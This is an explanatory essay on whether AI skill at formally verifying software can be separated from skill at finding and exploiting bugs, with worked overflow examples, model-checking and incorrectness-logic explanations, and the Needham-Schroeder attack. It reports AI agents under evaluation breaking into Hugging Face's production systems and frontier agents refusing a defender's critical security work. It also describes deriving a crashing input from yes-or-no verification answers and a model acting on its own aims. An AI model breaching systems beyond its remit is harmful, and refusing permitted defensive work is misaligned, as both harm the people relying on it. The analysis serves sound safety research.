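# Whether skill at verifying software can be separated from skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

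## What are verification, bug finding and exploitation, and what would it mean to separate them?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should on every input the proof covers. Vulnerability discovery is the search for bugs that an attacker could use, and exploitation is turning such a bug into an attack. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do all three to some degree. So it matters whether an AI that is very good at proving software correct will also be very good at breaking into it, and whether anyone could build one with only the first skill.

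### The terms, in one small program

Suppose a server receives messages over a network, and each message carries a user's name and a number n, the length of the name in bytes. A few lines of C, a common programming language, copy the name into a 64-byte stretch of memory called a buffer. A counter i starts at 0. While i is less than n, a loop copies byte i and adds 1 to i.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must never do. For this loop, it might be that the loop writes only to positions 0 to 63 of the buffer, whatever the message. This is an example of memory safety, the property that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. A program violates memory safety if it writes past the end of a buffer or uses memory after giving it back. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities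 to memory-safety bugs.

To prove the specification, a verification tool needs to know something about the loop that holds on every pass. An invariant is a fact that stays true every time a loop or function reaches a given point; here, i is never below 0 and never above n when the loop comes round to its test. From the invariant and the code the tool derives proof obligations, the logical formulas that someone has to prove if the program is to meet its specification. The important one here is:

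if 0 ≤ i < n, then i < 64.

As the code stands, this obligation is false, for example when n = 65 and i = 64. Those values are a counterexample, which is a specific input or program state that makes the obligation false. A message with n = 65 does make the loop write one byte too far. If the programmer adds a line that rejects any message with n above 64, the obligation gains the assumption n ≤ 64 and becomes true for all whole numbers.

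Another way to repair the proof is to leave the loop alone and make n ≤ 64 a condition on calling it. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, give the standard notation, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if the command C starts in a state that satisfies the precondition P, then every run that finishes ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition Q. With n ≤ 64 as the precondition, the loop is correct as written, and the calling code becomes responsible for checking the length. The tool can then check each caller against this contract without analyzing the loop again, and verifying anything larger than a single function depends on this method.

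Several kinds of program do the mechanical part. A solver decides whether any values make a logical formula true. Given the constraints 0 ≤ i < n and i ≥ 64, for example, the widely used solver Z3 can return the pair above. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it would reject a proof about the copying loop that had one unjustified line. Lean and Rocq, two systems for writing machine-checked proofs, both rely on a proof checker.

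Model checking automatically explores a program's possible states, often up to a fixed bound. A model checker would follow the copying loop through each value of i and stop at the first bad write. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection*, tested a model checker and several language models on two short C programs. In one program, a running sum comes close to the largest number its variable can hold but never exceeds it. Every language model reported an overflow, which was a false alarm, meaning a reported bug that cannot occur when the real program runs. The model checker correctly reported none in 0.73 seconds. A reader could easily see that the other program was harmless, but it contained a loop of a billion steps. The model checker took 46 seconds to check the first million, so at that rate the full loop would take nearly 13 hours.

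A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for crashes, without any logical analysis of the code. If it kept sending our server random messages, it would soon send a name that was too long. Since the copying code is only part of the server, a tester would first write a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to one entry point of a library for testing or verification. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), AI agents can write these harnesses, run the fuzzer, read the results and propose fixes. A week of fuzzing without a crash is encouraging, but it covers only the inputs the fuzzer ran.

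### From a property to an attack

Verification starts with stating a property. Memory safety is easy to state because it means nearly the same thing for every program. It is much harder to write down what a web browser should do with every page on the internet. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats this as a difficulty that better AI only partly relieves, since people still have to know what they want.

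The next step is to prove the property, which is slow to do by hand. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took 20 person-years.

Finding a violation appears to be a different task. Li and Song write that bug finding means looking for evidence of one feasible defect, while verification has to establish that there are none. They mention the maintainers of the Linux kernel, who used to receive two or three AI-generated bug reports a week and within about two years were receiving five to ten a day. Enough of the reports were correct that the project needed more maintainers. But the maintainers can't tell from correct reports, however many they receive, how many bugs are left.

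The next step after a violation is an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect the attacker wants. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) follow one real bug to this stage in *CyberDualEval*, a benchmark of security tasks for AI models. The bug is in bzread(), a function in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The function handles errors poorly, which could lead to a write outside the proper memory. An analyst who explains that much has found the flaw. A "proof of concept", which is not a mathematical proof, is a minimal input that makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool. It shows that the bug is real and that an input can reach it. It does not show that an attacker could do any harm, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The published exploit for the same bug opens a remote shell, a command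 line on someone else's server.

In an attack on a live network, an exploit is one tool among many. The attacker has to find a vulnerable machine, get in, and move from there to something valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks. In April 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could carry out multi-stage attacks when testers directed it to and gave it network access.

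Defenders and attackers both do work in the early and late stages. CSET notes that defenders need exploits to check whether a patch has fixed the flaw, and an attacker can use a model checker.

### Why it matters who does the proving

The question arises in practice from a family of AI safety proposals called "guaranteed safe AI", which would base safety on checked proofs instead of trust in the AI. These proposals have three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

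*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives a strong version of the idea, based on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes little computation. The paper cites a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A person could therefore accept a proof from an AI with unknown or even hostile aims, because the checker would reject a false proof whoever wrote it. Tegmark's short talk *Provably Safe AI* describes the resulting division of labour, in which a human writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and the program is accepted only if the proof passes the small checker.

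The hard part is now building the prover, which has to be very good. The limited data suggest that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the code. Linux has about 40 million lines, some 4,000 times as many as seL4, so even on an optimistic estimate of 8 person-years for seL4, Linux would take about 128 million. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from very few projects, but the scale explains why the proposals call for AI. AI has improved quickly on smaller tasks. In the tests Tegmark reported, its success rate at proving that finished code met its specification had risen from 68% to 96% in the year before the talk. When the AI also had to write the code, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language made for verification, and on 27% in Lean.

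Suppose that a prover strong enough for the job is also a strong attacker. The checker still protects people from bad proofs, but not from whatever else the model can do, for instance if someone steals it or if it pursues its own aims outside the proving task. Tegmark and Omohundro expect every artificial general intelligence to hack at the level of today's best human hackers, and their remedy is infrastructure with proofs of its own security. That infrastructure takes time to build, so if a model gains both skills together, it will be a capable attacker before it has finished the proofs that would keep it out, and the world's unverified software will be exposed in the meantime.

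### One skill or different crafts

One simple position is that proving software safe and breaking it are the same skill. Anyone who wants to prove the copying loop safe or attack it has to understand exactly what happens when n is 65. On this view, provers and attackers differ in what they do with that understanding.

Claude Mythos Preview is the usual example given for the view that these skills cannot be separated. The newsletter report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and that its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A thesis on AI provers, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), gives much the same explanation. Some researchers already act as if this view were true. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics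 via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether C programs violate stated properties, warns that such training could make automated vulnerability discovery easier if it worked on real codebases, and withholds the trained model.

The Mythos case shows that offensive skill can develop without offensive training. It does not show that training in verification produces that skill, because general coding ability is much broader than skill with invariants and Lean proofs.

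The opposite position is that these are different skills that share some background knowledge. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes two gaps that an attacker can use. A proof closes the gap between the program and its specification, but not the one between the specification and the world, because the specification may omit something or the machine may leak a secret through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes. An attacker who uses the second gap is thinking about things that the prover has reasonably assumed away. Exploitation also requires its own knowledge. CSET explains that to exploit a memory bug, an attacker often has to arrange the target's memory precisely and get past runtime defences that do not appear in the vulnerable code.

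Some evidence suggests that the abilities can advance at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, but could not determine whether it was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities for the same money. This supports the "different crafts" view less than it seems to, because good benchmarks existed for exploits but not for discovery, and part of the unevenness may come from that difference in measurement. The comparison also did not include verification.

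### Four senses of "separable"

The two positions are partly answers to different questions, because "separable" can mean at least four things, and the skills could be separable in one sense but not in another.

The logical sense concerns whether a method for one task yields a method for the other. The copying loop suggests that it sometimes does, since the failed obligation came with an input that breaks the program. In one real case, formal verification of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, turned up an attack that would have let an adversary impersonate a client. Whether this holds in general is a question about logic and tools, and the answer doesn't depend on whether AI exists.

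These abilities are separable within a model if they vary independently from one AI to the next, which is an empirical question. Even logically similar tasks can be separable in this sense if models learn one much more easily than the other. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives a reason to expect some separation, since it treats even the transfer from proving mathematical theorems to producing verified software as non-trivial. Exploitation is further still from mathematical proof, so skill at proofs may not carry over to it.

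Two abilities are separable by training if a developer can remove one and keep the other. A correlation between the abilities across models does not establish whether this is possible. Skill at proving and skill at attacking might rise together only because every company trains on much the same mixture of code, in which case a different mixture could separate them. Two abilities could also differ a good deal in level and still be hard to separate, because both depend on the same understanding of code and damage to that understanding would hurt both.

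Separability by deployment means that the system around an unchanged model can deliver proofs without delivering attacks. The system might release only proofs that a checker has accepted, refuse requests for exploits, or admit only vetted users. Such rules can also block defenders. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked frontier AI agents to help with its defence, but they refused some of the critical work, so the company switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's controls.

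## Is the search for a proof also a search for a bug?

Logically, the two searches are very close, because each looks for what the other has to rule out. A claim that a program is safe covers all of its inputs:

for every input x, the program run on x keeps to its specification.

A claim that the program has a bug needs only one:

there is an input x on which the program breaks its specification.

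Either a program meets its specification or there is a counterexample, a case in which the program violates it. A correct proof that the program meets its specification therefore rules out every counterexample, so finding even one shows that no such proof exists.

To prove that an obligation holds for all values, a verification tool negates it and passes the negation to a solver. If some values make the negation true, the solver returns them as a counterexample. If no values do, the solver can derive a contradiction from the negation, and that derivation is the proof. Tihanyi and colleagues describe formal verification as having two possible results, a proof that the property holds or a concrete run in which it fails.

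A proof that code is correct looks very different from a demonstration of a bug, though. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) examines the refutation proofs behind Verus, a verifier that turns Rust programs into formulas for the solver Z3. One example is a short function that replaces the last item of one list with the contents of another. Z3's proof that the function is correct ran to 10,003 lines, about 82% of which was low-level reasoning, such as showing that a term equals itself. If the function had been wrong, a pair of short lists would have shown it, and anyone could have confirmed the bug by running the code.

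### Eight bad values out of 65,536

Suppose a server reads a 16-bit number len from a message, so len can be anything from 0 to 65,535. The code sets a 16-bit variable called total to len + 8, to leave room for a header. It checks that total ≤ 64 and then copies len bytes into a 64-byte buffer.

This looks safe, since len + 8 ≤ 64 implies len ≤ 56. But a 16-bit variable can't hold a number above 65,535, and a larger sum wraps round and starts again from 0, like the odometer of an old car. The value in total is therefore the remainder when len + 8 is divided by 65,536, and the proof obligation is:

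if (len + 8) mod 65,536 ≤ 64, then len ≤ 64.

The solver receives the negation, which is that (len + 8) mod 65,536 ≤ 64 and len > 64. If the sum does not wrap, total is len + 8, so len is at most 56, which contradicts len > 64. If the sum wraps, len is at least 65,528 and total is between 0 and 7, so the check passes even though len is far above 64. The obligation therefore fails for exactly the values of len from 65,528 to 65,535. When len is 65,528, for instance, total is 0 and the code tries to copy 65,528 bytes into a space for 64.

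Someone who only wanted to prove the code safe would have worked through the same two cases. The proof succeeds in the first case but fails in the second, and trying to finish it there produces a list of the inputs an attacker needs.

Random testing finds this bug slowly. Eight of the 65,536 values are bad, so a random test hits one with probability 1 in 8,192, and a run of 1,000 random tests would miss all eight almost nine times in ten. A good tester would try 65,535 early, because extreme values often cause trouble, and a computer can try all 65,536 almost instantly. If len and total each had 64 bits, there would still be eight bad values, but the chance of hitting one at random would be 1 in 2^61. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 73 years on average. The argument by cases would change only in the size of the modulus.

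The fix is to check that len ≤ 56 before adding 8. The sum is then at most 64, so it cannot wrap, and the copy writes no further than position 55 of a buffer that ends at position 63. The solver now searches for a length that is both at most 56 and greater than 64, and none exists. The new check accepts every length the old one did except the eight bad ones.

### Unrolling the program

The example has no loop for the solver to analyze. Real programs have many, and a formula that describes a loop has to cover every pass through it. Bounded model checking handles this by limiting the number of passes. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) explain in *The C Bounded Model Checker* how their tool, CBMC, does this for C programs.

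CBMC first collects the properties to check. The programmer can write some of them, and the tool can add others automatically, for example that every array access stays inside the array. It then replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body, translates the result into a logical formula that treats numbers bit by bit, and adds the negation of the properties. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) writes the formula that reaches the solver as:

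there exist states x₀, …, x_k such that Init(x₀) and T[k] and not P[k+1].

Init(x₀) means that the program can start in state x₀, T[k] means that each state follows from the previous one by a step of the program, and P[k+1] means that none of the k + 1 states is an error. A solution lists every state of a failing run. If there is no solution, the program has no failing run within the limit.

Kroening and his co-authors run the bounded model checker CBMC on a nine-line function meant to return a number's absolute value. CBMC reports success at first, but only because the function contains no properties to check. With the check for arithmetic overflow turned on, the solver takes about 4 milliseconds to find the one input that fails, −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in a 32-bit variable. Whether CBMC produces a proof or finds a bug therefore depends on which properties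 the user has it check. Tihanyi and colleagues note that bounded model checking works well for memory errors but does not deal with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a text field.

The next program stores a user's name in a 16-byte buffer and a password elsewhere in memory. Given a 16-character name, it prints the name followed by the password, "secret!". Set to follow 20 passes of the loop, CBMC produces a run in which the program writes to position 16, one past the end of the buffer. After the programmer adds a test that limits names to 15 characters, CBMC reports that it has proved all the properties.

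The limit on passes can change the result. In another of their programs, which takes and releases a lock, CBMC finds nothing wrong when it follows one pass of the loop but finds a violation when it follows two. To guard against this, the tool can also try to prove that the loop never needs more passes than it has followed. For a binary search through 16 items, CBMC proves that six passes are enough, so the result holds for every run. This proof is impossible when a loop has no upper limit, and Kroening and colleagues say that CBMC is then useful only for finding bugs.

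### Starting from a rough model

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement takes the opposite approach. A bounded model checker looks at some of the program's behaviour exactly, whereas this method looks at all of it roughly and adds detail only where it has to. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, set it out as a loop:

1. Build a simplified model that merges many real states into one. Every real run has a counterpart in the model, but the model may also allow runs that the real system does not.
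2. Check the model. If no run of the model breaks the property, no real run does either, and the proof is finished.
3. If the model has a bad run, test whether the real system can follow it. If it can, report a bug.
4. If it can't, find the first point where the real system has to leave the bad run, split the merged state at that point into smaller ones, and return to step 2.

The paper's example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. If the model merges green and yellow into a single state called "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the model could stay there forever. The real light can't do this, so the method splits "go", which removes the false counterexample.

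The loop works equally well on both versions of the length check, so the user does not have to decide beforehand whether to look for a bug or a proof. If the first model keeps no information about len, it allows a run in which the code passes its check and copies too much. To test that run against the real program, the tool uses a solver to look for a value of len that passes the check and is greater than 64. For the original code, the solver returns a value such as 65,528, and the tool reports a bug. For the repaired code, no such value exists, so the tool adds len ≤ 56 to the model, checks it again, and finishes with a proof.

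For a class of properties of systems with finitely many states, Clarke and colleagues guarantee that the loop ends with either a real counterexample or a proof. They applied it to a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines that two existing versions of their model checker could not handle. After three rounds of refinement, the new method found a subtle error. Kroening, Groce and Clarke describe the same loop for C programs, where the simplified model tracks only whether certain chosen facts are true.

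Present-day verifiers combine many such methods. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (Baier, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) is a tutorial on one of these verifiers. CPAchecker returns TRUE if it proves that a program meets its specification, FALSE if it proves that the program does not, and UNKNOWN if it reaches its limits first. The tutorial demonstrates it on two nearly identical programs. Both start with arbitrary numbers n and x, set y to n − x, and then repeatedly subtract 1 from x and add 1 to y while x is greater than y. The first program signals an error if x + y ever differs from n, which can't happen, and CPAchecker returns TRUE. The second signals an error if x drops below y, which happens when n = 3 and x starts at 2, and the same command returns FALSE together with the failing path. As evidence that CPAchecker is useful, the tutorial cites more than 240 bugs that it has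 helped to find in Linux device drivers.

For tools of this kind, skill at proving is hard to separate from skill at finding violations, because improving the solver or the refinement step improves both. This need not be true of an AI that writes proofs another way, such as by guessing invariants that have worked for similar code.

### Getting a crash from yes-or-no answers

Hiding the counterexamples, so that users learn only whether a program is safe, does not in principle separate the skills. Users can still reconstruct a crashing input from a series of yes-or-no answers.

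Suppose an oracle, an imaginary device that is always right, can tell whether a program is safe on all n-bit inputs that begin with a given string of bits. This is an ordinary verification question with an extra precondition, so a prover that accepts preconditions can take it as input. Suppose also that the oracle has already declared the program unsafe on some n-bit input. An attacker can then ask whether the program is safe on every input that begins with 0. If it isn't, the attacker chooses 0 as the first bit. If it is, some crashing input must begin with 1, so the attacker chooses 1. The attacker then adds a 0 after the chosen bit and asks again.

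The procedure has its own invariant, that at least one crashing input always begins with the bits chosen so far. After n questions the attacker has chosen all n bits, so those bits are a crashing input.

For the faulty length check, n is 16. The program is safe whenever len begins with 0, which covers the values up to 32,767. It is also safe when len begins with 10, with 110, and so on. The first thirteen answers are therefore "safe", which gives thirteen 1s. Every value that begins with thirteen 1s is bad, so the last three answers are "unsafe" and give three 0s. The result is 1111111111111000, or 65,528 in decimal. Finding this value took 16 questions, while random testing would need an average of 8,192 tests to find a bad value.

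The method becomes slow when inputs are large. A 64 MiB file contains 2^29 bits, so the attacker could need up to 2^29 questions, which would take about 17 years at one second each. The attacker could sometimes avoid most of this by starting with an ordinary file and searching over only a few suspicious fields, but this works only if changing those fields alone can cause a crash.

A more serious problem is that a real prover, unlike an oracle, can fail to prove that safe code is safe. Its failure therefore does not imply a bug, as Raad, Vanegue and colleagues point out in *A General Approach to Under-approximate Reasoning about Concurrent Programs*. If the attacker treats "no proof found" as "unsafe", the search can move into a part of the input space that contains no crash. Running the program on the final input will expose the mistake, but the attacker then has to go back and try other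 branches. If the prover fails often, the number of branches to try can double with every input bit.

The successful proofs are still useful to the attacker, because they remove inputs from the search. A prover that gets stuck after the thirteen "safe" answers in the example has already ruled out 65,528 of the 65,536 possible lengths, and testing any of the remaining eight causes the overflow. How much a real prover helps an attacker therefore depends on how much it can prove about a program that is not entirely safe.

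### Programs with no limit

The symmetry between proofs and bugs weakens when a program can take inputs of any length or run for any length of time. If some input crashes the program, a search can still find it in a finite time. The search lists all possible inputs and runs the first for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, so every input eventually gets enough steps to reach any crash it causes. But a user who has waited a year without seeing a crash cannot tell whether the program is safe or the crash is still to come.

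No equivalent method can eventually prove every safe program safe. If one existed, running it alongside the search for crashes would decide whether any given program can crash, because every program is either safe or unsafe and one of the two would always finish. This would also decide whether any given program ever stops, because one can add a deliberate crash at the end of a program that has no other way to crash. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program stops. *SYNERGY* (Gulavani, Henzinger and colleagues, 2006) describes checking safety properties as undecidable for interesting programs.

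This matters less for AI provers than it might seem, because nobody needs to verify every possible program, and programmers who want a proof can write code that is easy to verify. The theorem also does not strictly apply to a computer with finite memory, because it has finitely many states, but there are usually far too many states for this to help.

As a result, a method may be good at finding bugs but poor at proving their absence, or the reverse. Gulavani and colleagues observe that testing succeeds when errors are easy to find, and verification succeeds when proofs are easy to find. Fuzzing finds crashes but does not prove that a large program is safe. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that it cannot show to be memory-safe, but it does not produce an input that would make that code fail. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2016) presents an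 algorithm that deliberately stores two kinds of facts about each procedure. It uses facts true of all runs to prove that bugs are absent, and facts true of some runs to prove that bugs exist. There would be little reason to store both if one kind could always be derived from the other.

The pairing of one proof with one failing input holds only for properties that a program breaks at a definite moment, such as memory safety. If the specification is that a server always eventually replies, a violation is a run that goes on forever without a reply, and no finite part of that run is enough to prove the violation. If the specification is that a secret key does not affect how long a calculation takes, a violation consists of two runs with different keys that take different amounts of time.

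### A logic for proving that bugs exist

Tony Hoare, after whom the Hoare triple is named, wrote in 2009 that it had been a "basic mistake" to set up proof in opposition to testing. Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare quote this remark at the start of *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, in which they try to bring the two together. Their paper builds on *Incorrectness logic* (2020), in which Peter O'Hearn gave rules for proving that a program has a bug.

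Both logics concern the set of states that a program C can reach when it starts from a state satisfying p. They differ in how a second set, q, relates to the reachable states:

- the Hoare triple {p} C {q}, as before, is true if every reachable state lies within q;
- the incorrectness triple [p] C [q] is true if every state in q is reachable.

A Hoare triple may therefore include states the program never reaches. If a loop starts with x = 0 and keeps adding 1, it is true that x ≥ −1 afterwards, although x never equals −1. The extra states don't undermine a proof of safety, because if the larger set contains no errors, the reachable states contain none either. But a tool that reports every error in the larger set will produce false alarms. An incorrectness triple may leave out reachable states, so it can miss bugs, but any errors it does describe are real.

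For the original length check, one true incorrectness triple starts from any 16-bit value of len and ends in an overflow with len between 65,528 and 65,535 and total equal to len − 65,528. Each of those eight end states can occur. The triple would still be true if its result kept only the state with len = 65,535, but not if the result were widened to "an overflow with len > 64", because a length of 100 fails the check and never reaches the copy. The result also has to give the value of total. *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) illustrates this with a program that sets y to 42 if x is even. Starting from y = 0, "y = 42 and x is even" is a valid result in incorrectness logic, but "y = 42" alone is not, because it includes unreachable states in which x is odd.

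A single incorrectness triple can cover many failing runs. This resembles how programmers think about bugs, since a programmer may wonder whether a long string will crash the program without having a particular string in mind. An ordinary test is the special case with one starting state and one final state.

Möller and colleagues prove that a Hoare triple {p} C {q} is false if and only if there is a true incorrectness triple [p′] C [q′] in which p′ lies within p and q′ contains something outside q. They describe this theorem as a check that their algebra behaves as it should, because the result is intuitively obvious for ordinary programs. It means that if a program is incorrect, one can always prove that it is in incorrectness logic, at least if one ignores limits on time and on how easily the sets can be written down.

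The proofs, however, are of different kinds. According to a slide by O'Hearn that Bruni and Gori reproduce, someone proving correctness can forget details along a path through the program but has to cover every path, whereas someone proving that a bug exists can ignore most paths but has to keep the details of the chosen one. Take a loop that starts at x = 0 and adds 1 on each pass, in a program that fails if x reaches 42,000,000. The invariant x ≥ 0 is enough to prove that x is never negative, but it doesn't help show that x reaches 42,000,000. That requires showing that x = n after n passes and that the loop can always get from one pass to the next. Möller and colleagues note that loop invariants are a complete method for proving Hoare triples about loops but not for proving incorrectness triples, and that one can't obtain the second theory just by reversing the first.

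This is probably the best logical reason to expect some separation between the skills. A prover trained mostly to find invariants would get a lot of practice discarding details that a bug finder needs. But it would still have to understand what each line of code does, which both logics require equally.

*U-Turn* (2025) traces two bug-finding tools, Pulse and Pulse-X, to O'Hearn's work on incorrectness logic. Bruni and Gori list what developers want from such a tool, including error reports in less than 15 minutes and, under stated assumptions, a theorem that it produces no false alarms. Under those assumptions, each error report from a tool with that guarantee proves that a bug is present. Finding out whether an attacker could use the bug takes further work, which solvers can also help with.

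### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

The classic case of one tool serving both purposes concerns a protocol instead of a program. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published it in 1978 as a way for two parties on a network to confirm each other's identity. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a secret key, which only they can use to decrypt it. Without the steps that fetch the public keys, the protocol consists of three messages:

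1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when Alice gets her number back, she should know that Bob is there. Bob should know the same about Alice after the third message. Paulson (2022) adds in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that they could then use the two numbers to compute a key for a private conversation.

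The protocol went 17 years without a known attack. A 1989 paper that Needham co-wrote contained a proof of it that turned out to be incorrect. Gavin Lowe of Oxford University reported an attack in 1995. The following year, Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* showed how the model checker FDR could discover it. FDR compares a model of a system with a model of what the system is allowed to do, and looks for a sequence of events that only the first permits.

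Lowe modelled one Alice, one Bob and an intruder with as much freedom as possible. The intruder is a normal user of the network with its own key. It can intercept any message, read those encrypted with its key, replay those it can't read, and send new ones made from whatever it has learned. Lowe then gave FDR two specifications. FDR verified the first, that Alice never completes a session with Bob unless Bob took part. The second reversed the roles, and FDR returned a sequence of eight events after which Bob completes a session with Alice, although Alice never tried to contact him.

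The attack begins when Alice opens an honest session with the intruder and sends it her random number. The intruder decrypts the message, encrypts the contents again with Bob's key, and sends them to Bob, posing as Alice. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. The intruder passes the reply on to Alice unopened. It looks like the reply she expects from the intruder, so she decrypts it and returns Bob's number, encrypted with the intruder's key. The intruder now knows Bob's number and sends it to him, and Bob concludes he is talking to Alice.

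The repair is to put Bob's name inside the encrypted part of the second message. Alice, who expects the intruder's name there, will then see Bob's and stop. Lowe made this change to the model and ran FDR again, and it found no attack. Such tests usually took less than two minutes.

That result covered only one Alice and one Bob, each running the protocol once. To extend it to any number of users and sessions, Lowe proved by hand that if an attack existed on a larger system, one would also exist on the small system that FDR had already checked. He assumed that the intruder can't guess secret keys or alter an encrypted message without decrypting it, and he warned that the proof does not hold for encryption that lets someone split an encrypted message into usable parts.

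The hand proof is largely a study of attacks. Lowe supposes that an intruder has impersonated someone, then works backwards to find which other sessions the intruder must have used to learn what it sent. If the intruder impersonates Alice to Bob, the only remaining possibility is that Alice really is trying to talk to Bob and the intruder just relays their messages.

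## What does a failed proof say about the code?

A failed proof sometimes means that the code has a bug, but usually it means that the proof is incomplete. The verifier's message can look the same in both cases, mainly because tools check large programs piece by piece. When a tool checks one loop or function on its own, a counterexample is a state in which that piece would fail, but the rest of the program may never produce that state.

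### A false alarm from a correct loop

The earlier copying loop starts with i = 0 and fills a 64-byte buffer one position at a time. If it runs while i ≠ n instead of while i < n, it is safe when n is a whole number from 0 to 64, because it never writes past position n − 1, which is at most 63.

A verifier that checks a single pass of the loop does not know how many passes came before. Without an invariant it has to allow i to be any number, and the proof obligation is:

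if i ≠ n and n ≤ 64, then i < 64.

This is false when i = 70 and n = 5, and the verifier reports those values. The program never reaches them, because when n is 5 the loop stops as soon as i is 5.

Adding the invariant i ≤ n repairs the proof. It is true at the start, when i is 0, and each pass preserves it because if i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n. The proof of the obligation can now use i ≤ n, which together with i ≠ n gives i < n ≤ 64.

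A fact can serve as a loop's invariant only if each pass preserves it, and some true facts fail this test. For example, i never equals 70, but a pass that started with i = 69 and n = 5 would end with i = 70, so the tool can't show that each pass preserves this fact. A useful invariant has to exclude the bad states and every state that leads to them.

Now suppose that n can be negative and the program checks only that n ≤ 64. If n is −1, i counts up from 0 and never equals n, so the loop writes past the end of the buffer. The verifier may still report the impossible state i = 70 and n = 5. The bug appears only when the tool tries to prove the invariant i ≤ n, which is false at the start if n is −1. A correct program and a vulnerable one can therefore produce the same failed obligation with the same impossible counterexample.

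### Other reasons for failure

*Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) divides failed proofs of C programs into three groups. The code may disagree with its specification, the contract of a loop or called function may be too weak, or the prover may be unable to finish a proof that exists.

Their tool distinguishes these causes by testing. It turns the specification into checks that run with the program, then tries many generated inputs. If a check fails, the code doesn't match the specification. If none fails, the tool replaces each loop and called function with any behavior its contract allows, and tests again. In one example, a loop changed only a counter, but its contract also allowed it to change an array. The second round of tests set an array element to 97,157, a check failed, and the tool reported that the contract was too weak. If both rounds cover every path without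 a failure, the remaining explanation is a limitation of the prover.

The same program shows a prover's limits. It works on an array whose first element is 0 and whose later elements are each at most one more than the element before. The element at position i is therefore at most i, so adding 1 to it can't overflow. A reader sees this quickly, but the proof needs induction, which the automatic prover did not attempt. The proof succeeded only when the bound on the elements was supplied as a lemma, a separate statement that other proofs can use.

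The tool found a reason for 824 of 848 failed proofs. In 776 of them, the code and the specification disagreed. But the researchers had made the failing programs by altering correct ones, so we can't infer from this how often a failed proof in ordinary work is caused by a bug.

A specification can also be wrong. If someone writes that our loop must stay within positions 0 to 62, a run with n = 64 violates the specification even though the program is fine. Running the code can't show whether the program or the specification is wrong, so someone has to decide what the program was meant to do.

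A verifier also needs a model of the code it leaves out, and a poor model causes false alarms. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 58 false alarms from Android device drivers that their system could not dismiss. In 21 cases, the stand-in for a called function omitted something that the real function guarantees. In nine, the analysis lacked a check made by the calling code. In 22, the analyzer had the relevant code but was too imprecise to use it.

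Some proofs fail only because of how they are organized. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes proofs that failed even though the solver had the mathematical facts it needed, because it had to process too much else at the same time. Restructuring these proofs worked better than adding facts.

### Repair the proof or report a bug

Current AI systems sort failures with some version of this procedure:

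1. Read the failed obligation and its counterexample, and trace the bad value back to the loop, caller or called function that supplied it.
2. Propose a fact that would exclude the counterexample, such as an invariant or a precondition.
3. Run the verifier again with the new fact.
4. Check whether the rest of the program guarantees that fact.
5. If it seems not to, build a concrete input that reaches the bad state, and run it.
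6. Report a bug if the program fails, and otherwise continue with the proof.

Few systems do all of this. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) gives an AI agent written instructions for deciding whether a failed Rust proof comes from a weak specification, a mismatch or a bug. For a mismatch or a bug, the agent must supply a concrete counterexample and a suggested fix.

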